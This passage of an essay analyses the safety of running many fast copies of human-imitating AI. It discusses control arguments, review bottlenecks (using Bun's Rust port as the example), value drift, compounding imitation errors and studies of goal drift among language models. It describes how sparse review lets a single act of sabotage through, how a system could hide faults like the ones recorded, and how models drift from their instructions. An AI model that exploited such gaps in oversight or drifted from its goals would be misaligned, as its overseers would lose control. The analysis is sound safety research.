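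Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed version of Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun seems to be running on millions of devices.

### When an inability argument fails

Many harms are out of reach only because people are too slow. Suppose a company replaces its master password every 30 days, and a skilled intruder would need 90 days to steal it. A copy of the intruder running at ordinary speed can't succeed, so an inability argument for this harm is sound. If thinking takes up 90% of the intruder's time and only the thinking speeds up, the copy can beat the deadline at just under four times human speed. At 100 times, it would need about ten days. The copy takes the same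 steps the intruder would have taken, but it finishes before the password changes, so the inability argument fails.

The argument can still hold if part of the task can't be sped up. If half of the 90 days is spent waiting for a particular employee to log in, thinking faster can't bring the total below 45 days. The developer then has to show that the wait is unavoidable, and that a fast copy couldn't shorten it by planning differently or by watching 50 employees at once. The developer also has to state the highest speed and the largest number of copies that the argument covers, and explain what would stop anyone, including someone who steals the model, from exceeding them.

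### Work that outruns its reviewers

Control arguments face a different difficulty, because the people who check a system's work don't speed up with it. Suppose a person can review a piece of work in a fifth of the time another person takes to write it. At 100 times human speed, one copy writes 100 days' worth of human work each day, and checking all of it takes 20 reviewers. Ten thousand such copies would need 200,000. In general, k copies running at s times human speed need k × s × r reviewers, where r is review time as a share of writing time. These figures assume that the copies and the reviewers work the same hours. If the copies work around the clock and the reviewers work 40 hours a week, a single copy at 100 times human speed needs 84 reviewers.

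The developer could keep one reviewer and release nothing unread. Writing and reviewing a piece of work used to take 1.2 units of time and now take 0.21, so the project goes 5.7 times faster instead of 100. Review now counts as waiting time in the bottleneck formula. This approach is as safe as review can make it, but it loses most of the benefit of speed, and a competitor may not accept the same limit.

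Alternatively, the one reviewer could check a random 5% of the work. This would soon reveal a common fault. But if the system can cause the harm with one act of sabotage, the reviewer has a 95% chance of never checking it. A control argument assumes that the system will pick its best opportunity, so checking 5% is far from enough.

Bun shows how quickly human review falls behind. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A careful engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 84 working weeks to read it all.

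Keeping up with the peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute would have taken 260 engineers. Sumner instead had two other copies of Claude review each change and told them to assume the change was wrong. He checked that these reviewers were catching errors, read a lot of the code himself, and relied on a test suite with about a million checks.

This worked well for Bun, although the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from an instruction that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the program worked for developers and failed for some users. As far as anyone knows, the copies made these mistakes while trying to do the job properly. A system that wanted to hide a fault could choose one like these. Work without a ready-made test suite, which includes most research, would be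 even harder to check.

### The effect on risk

Acceleration affects the risk estimate through P(able). Suppose a developer judges that one copy at ordinary speed has a 0.01 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and that a system able to cause one would try and succeed with probability 0.05. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If running a million fast copies raises P(able) to 0.9 and the second factor stays the same, the risk becomes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is 90 times as high. These figures are illustrative, and the second factor might change, since the speed and number of copies could also affect what they want.

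With an acceptable limit of 0.1%, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, the single copy passes, but the fleet's risk is 45 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer has to show that the second factor is no more than 1 in 10 for the single copy, but below about 1 in 900 for the fleet.

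## Do motives stay human when the system runs faster?

A fleet of fast copies can meet a strict limit on risk only if it has much the same motives as the single copy its developer tested. There is good reason to expect this, because a faster computer carries out the same operations in the same order, so speed alone changes no goal. If a developer could speed up a copied accountant and everything around it together, so that the same letters arrived after the same number of thoughts, the copy would make the same decisions as at ordinary speed. On this view, the claim that the copies have human-like motives still holds when they run faster, even where the claim that they have human-level ability fails.

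Speeding up the system doesn't speed up the world around it. For a copy running at 100 times human speed, waiting an hour for a client's reply is like waiting about four days, and only other copies can converse at its pace. Its experience soon becomes very different from anything its demonstrator has been through. Experience changes people, so it may also change the copy's motives, even though its program stays the same.

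### More time in which to drift

Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind or a group of minds pursues. Suppose that in each subjective hour a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a way that lasts and that its demonstrator would have rejected. After h hours, the chance that this has happened at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^h

| How long the copy runs | Subjective hours | Chance of a lasting deviation |
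|---|---|---|
| One subjective year without a break | 8,760 | 0.9% |
| A human career | 80,000 | 8% |
| Twenty subjective years without a break | 175,200 | 16% |
| One calendar year at 100 times human speed | 876,000 | 58% |
| Ten calendar years at 100 times human speed | 8,760,000 | 99.98% |

An employer could accept an 8% risk that a copy's motives would change over a whole career, and might never notice that risk. But if the same copy ran at high speed for a year with the same hourly risk, its motives would more likely than not have changed by the end.

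The rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on whether it stays constant. The rate could fall, since many people become more settled as they get older. If it halved every ten subjective years, the total risk would stay below about 16% however long the copy ran. The rate could also rise, since nobody knows what happens to a person's character after 300 years.

Drift of this kind can happen even when imitation succeeds. The copy may change exactly as its demonstrator would have if she had lived for 300 years among copies of herself. The motivational claim would then still be true, because the copy would want what she would want in the same position. But the claim would offer little reassurance, since there is no more evidence about 300-year-old people than about people with absolute power.

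How much a copy can drift also depends on whether it can learn. If Byrnes is right that imitation does not copy the way a person learns over months, a system with fixed weights can change only through what is in its context, and restarting it with an empty context undoes the change. If a developer adds continual learning to make the copy more useful, drift can persist after a restart.

### Errors that build on one another

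A copy can also move away from its demonstrator by making mistakes, and the number of mistakes can grow faster than the length of the run. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) put the result in terms of mistakes. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that its demonstrator meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. In this worst case of the compounding that Cunningham described, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track.

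Suppose a copied clerk files forms alternately in a left and a right tray, and decides by looking at where the last form went. It slips once in every 1,000 forms. After a slip, every form goes into the wrong tray until another slip happens to put things right. Over 100 forms, about 4.7 end up in the wrong tray on average. Over 1,000 forms the figure is about 284, so ten times as much work produces 60 times as many errors. (The numbers come from a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote.)

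In the worst case, an imitator's mistakes grow with the square of the number of steps it takes, until nearly every step is wrong. A copy running at 100 times human speed takes 100 times as many steps in a calendar year, so it could make up to 10,000 times as many mistakes as a copy running at human speed. Most of these would be blunders, not changes of motive. But the demonstrations provide no evidence of what the demonstrator would do or want in situations they don't cover, so the copy's motives could also stop matching hers there.

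The growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that an imitator can avoid it under certain conditions. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own. Training must penalise the imitator according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to her action, as the training of language models does. The same parameters must produce every step, and the total payoff of a run must stay within a fixed range R. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − d the imitator's expected payoff falls short of hers by no more than

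8R × log(2N/d) / n

where N is the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear. Let the payoff be 1 if a run stays honest to the end and 0 if it doesn't. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and d at 1%, the imitator's chance of staying honest is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the run has 100 steps or 100,000.

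In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen in longer runs, which agreed with the theory. The result for generating text was similar but less clear.

The guarantee is weaker for real people because they are partly unpredictable. Foster and colleagues show that if payoffs build up at every step, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length of the run. If there is a single payoff at the end, as in the honesty example, a longer run still does no harm, although the imitator may need many more demonstrations than it would for a predictable person.

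The theorem requires each demonstration to cover a whole run, which is the harder condition to meet for a fast copy. To apply the theorem to a copy that works for 100 subjective years, a developer would need thousands of records of people who each worked for 100 years. So the theorem removes one reason to think that long runs must go wrong, but it guarantees nothing for runs longer than a human life.

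Ross and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, called DAgger. The imitator acts, the demonstrator marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds her answers to the training data and trains again. If she can recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the run. DAgger does not need demonstrations of the right length in advance, but it needs a person who can look at the situations the imitator gets into.

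### People who can't keep up

Cohen's HSIFAUH depends on people in the same way, because it defers to a household whenever it would learn enough from their choice. In the 2019 discussion of his proposal, Wei Dai objected that a fast imitation processes far more information than the real household can. When the people step in, they act on a small part of the history. Because the system learns from their actions, it gives increasing weight to models of people who never saw the rest or have forgotten it.

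Cohen conceded part of this and withdrew one of the uses he had suggested, in which imitations would learn new skills from a textbook. He still thought imitations could do other tasks competently, even if the people they imitated had time to review only the last 100 or so actions before choosing the next one.

Dai asked how anyone could help with a half-written program on that basis. Cohen replied that the person could search the record for the instruction that began the project and rely on good comments and documentation. He accepted Dai's description of the result as a programmer who has amnesia between steps but can read old notes. He added that one step could be a large piece of the program.

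Suppose the people at the keyboard take one action a minute and the copy takes 100. If the system asks for help once in every 1,000 actions, the household gets a request every ten minutes. Reading the last 100 actions at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes. One household can therefore barely keep up with one copy, and it sees only a tenth of what the copy has done since the previous request. Ten thousand copies would need 10,000 households, each working in shifts around the clock.

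Cohen also considered training the system first and then running it without further questions. This removes the bottleneck but gives up the correction.

People also correct one another outside any training procedure. A colleague notices that someone has become bitter, or a sister tells them that their new scheme is mad. For a copy running at 100 times human speed, the 64 hours from five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday amount to almost nine months. If the copy takes up a strange idea on Friday evening, it can build on that idea for months before anyone comes in to work to notice.

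A commenter on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* suggested that some of the good conduct of AI systems in general might depend on dealing with people. In a huge, fast collective, each instance would meet a person perhaps a thousand times less often. The post's author agreed that such a collective would not operate under normal conditions. He was fairly optimistic that good conduct would carry over, but had no evidence from such a system.

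### Copies in one another's company

Another commenter thought that a huge population of humanlike minds, even one that began from a friendly original, would be so unfamiliar to its members that ideas spreading within it could become extreme. The commenter J Bostock expected a collective of AI systems to go "horrendously", citing language models left to talk to each other for a long time, whose conversations soon turn to spirals, candles and the void.

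Ko and Geiping (2026) have since studied such conversations more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Some debates paired two instances of the same model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and compared where the conversations ended up.

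Debates between two instances of the same model began similarly, then moved towards an ending typical of that model, whatever the topic. For each model, Ko and Geiping divided the distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread among its own endings. A score above 1 means that the model's endings form a separate group, and the scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.1. The pattern was similar when they told both speakers simply to discuss the topic, so the supporter and opponent roles had not caused it.

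Different models also influenced one another unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and passed on habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In a mixed population, the model that best resists influence may spread its character to the others, and that character might not be the one the developer would prefer.

Ko and Geiping also describe earlier findings. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One suggested explanation is that each speaker slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, and the effect compounds. Li and others found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

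These studies measured style, opinions and personality, which may change while a model's motives, if it has any, stay the same. The topic of conversation also affects how much a model changes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in conversations on several kinds of topic, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind and another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved far from it when discussing emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware.

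Work may therefore keep a collective steadier than idle talk does, but only up to a point. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on much longer coding sessions and found that 17 drifted past its threshold of 0.30, on a measure where the largest drift was 1.00. The models were reading transcripts of other systems' sessions, so the study does not show how far each would drift in a long session of its own.

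Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to measuring goals. They had models manage a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. Their measure of drift was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that serve the goal − money in shares that don't) / total money

so a score of 0 means perfect loyalty to the instructions and 1 means complete abandonment. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

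The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too. Versions that reason before acting did better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

A model's record of its past actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. This is worrying for a developer who wants to redirect a copy after years of subjective time, although a 25-step simulation is only weak evidence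 about a run with millions of steps. A further experiment, in which models ranked emergency room patients, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

All these models had further training after imitation, and none is a faithful copy of a person. They are better evidence about the AI collectives that developers could build soon than about a community of emulations. The nearest evidence about such a community is human history, in which isolated groups have sometimes adopted very strange beliefs but have mostly kept farming, trading and raising children.

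### Copies that multiply faster

A population can drift even if none of its members changes. One commenter on the IABIED post described an "evolutionary" failure, in which copies with a stronger desire to reproduce or gather resources become more common. Different experiences would soon make even exact copies differ. Copies could also design their successors on purpose, so a few generations might bring changes that would take natural evolution millions of years.

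Suppose that one copy in a million has come to think that there should be more copies like itself, and that the ratio of such copies to the rest grows by 10% each subjective year. After 72 subjective years, they still make up only about one copy in 1,000, and almost nobody would have noticed a change. After 145, they make up half the population. At 100 times human speed, the first 72 years take about nine calendar months, and all 145 take less than 18.

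A wish for many descendants is a human motive, so each of these copies might be motivationally bounded, but the population as a whole would no longer resemble the people its developer chose to copy. This can happen only if copies influence how many successors they have and pass on their changes of character. If the developer decides how many copies to run and starts each one from the same stored original, those changes cannot accumulate this way.

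Notes and advice can still evolve. Another commenter imagined that copies would share useful ways of prompting themselves. The most effective and persuasive prompts would spread furthest and might eventually affect what the copies pursue. Restarting every copy from the original would not stop this if each new copy began by reading the previous generation's collected prompts.

The commenter who described evolutionary failure saw two other ways a collective could go wrong. Outsiders could win over or retrain part of it. He mentioned the dispute between Israelis and Palestinians, in which decent people take opposite sides, so a campaign might also split a collective of decent copies. A collective could also fail as organisations do, by producing results that none of its members wants and no single member can prevent. Every copy might then keep its demonstrator's motives, but the collective would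 still not act on them.

### Precautions and what they cost

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* proposes several rules for a collective of emulations and recommends similar ones for AI systems. No instance should run for more than twenty subjective years, and most of the population should be less than one subjective year removed from the original person. Every older instance should have a newer one monitoring it, and the copies should agree not to compete in ways that drive out caution. The paper concedes that these measures have some drawbacks, but argues that billions of clever people working for twenty years each would still be very powerful.

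Running each copy for less time does not reduce the chance that some copy drifts if the total amount of thought stays the same. A developer who wants 876,000 hours of thought can run one copy for 100 subjective years or 100 copies for one year each. On the earlier assumption, the chance of at least one lasting deviation is about 58% either way. With 100 copies, though, a deviation will probably affect only one of them, and it will end when that copy's year does.

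Limiting how long each copy runs also limits how much experience it can gain. At 100 times human speed, a copy limited to twenty subjective years would run for 73 calendar days, so a medical trial that follows patients for a year would take five generations of copies. A copy limited to one subjective year would run for less than four days. If a new copy needs three subjective months to understand a project, it would spend a quarter of a one-year limit catching up, compared with about 1% of a twenty-year limit.

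Keeping most of the population young would also mean retiring nearly every copy just as it became good at the work. Suppose the population is steady, every copy runs for at least a year, and those that continue all run to twenty years. Each copy that continues spends 19 years as an older copy, so fewer than one in 19 can continue if copies in their first year are to remain the majority. The collective would also need copies that accept early retirement, which not every copied person would.

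Supervision takes up labour. If 40% of the copies are more than a year old and each has a full-time observer, another 40% do nothing but watch, which leaves 60% to do the work. Losing two fifths of a billion fast workers hardly matters against humanity, but it might matter against a rival collective without observers.

In return, the developer gets two chances to stop a bad decision. In the earlier example, a copy has a 16% chance of having drifted by the end of its twenty years, and an observer less than a year old has a chance below 0.9%. If the two drifted independently, the chance that both had drifted would be about 0.14%.

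The experiment by Menon and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that newcomers would be independent. A newcomer has to read an older copy's record to understand what it is doing, and several models that did not drift on their own did so after reading such a record. Passing on a summary instead may not help, because *ContextEcho* found that compressing a long session did not reliably reset the drift. *Drift No More* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. In it, a group of language models in a long conversation gradually lost coordination, and above all stopped keeping to their roles. They did much better with software that repeatedly steered them back towards a fixed reference and cleared out old information. But keeping models to their assigned roles is a simpler task than judging whether another model's aims have changed.

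Observers who are copies of the same person can notice that an older copy no longer thinks as they do, but they share whatever blind spots the original person had. Another commenter on the IABIED post thought that for this reason even a benevolent person's copies would probably cause a disaster together.

The author answered Bostock's example by proposing a test. Developers could keep adding fresh instances to a long conversation between AI systems, show each one only the last few messages, and tell it to look out for nonsense. The fresh instances could warn the older ones or even replace them. He expected the conversation to stay fairly normal but become unproductive and go round in circles. An instance that has read so little is hard to corrupt, but it would also miss a plan that an older instance had carried out in small steps over several subjective months.

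A commenter replied that fixes of this kind leave behind the problems nobody thought of. If the same text can mislead every new instance, regularly adding new instances would replace one bad pattern with another that spreads to them more easily. Copies might also reach odd conclusions about right and wrong only after they had held power for a while, and a fresh observer would see nothing wrong until it had held power too. The author had suggested giving each instance slightly different filters and software that rewords incoming messages, so that no single text would work on all of them. This could slow the spread of a bad idea, but it would make communication somewhat less clear and do little about conclusions that each copy reaches by itself.

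The author relied most on simple moral commitments, expecting that new instances would keep arriving with a firm rule against killing people and would notice and intervene if part of the collective were building weapons to wipe out humanity. Bostock doubted that AI systems would keep applying such rules to humans, since people think it wrong to lie to one another but few extend that rule to pets or bedbugs. Bostock expected emulations to keep roughly human morals because they would be the same kind of thing as people, and saw no reason to expect this of language models.

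Even if the rule held, it would exclude only the worst outcome. The author concedes that government by one person's copies might be "suboptimal and undemocratic", and he does not claim to have a plan that works. He told Steven Byrnes that relying on such a collective would be deeply irresponsible and carry a worryingly high chance of extinction. He claims only that its chance of failure is no higher than 90%.

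Competition makes precautions harder to maintain. The commenter who described evolutionary failure thought that a collective could probably avoid it by restarting often enough. But whoever ran a collective without restarts would win any conflict, and most other measures that trade effectiveness for safety would put their users at the same disadvantage. The author agrees that developers with human-level AI would probably not wait years for a careful collective to produce results. He expects them to build faster, cleverer and more unified minds instead.
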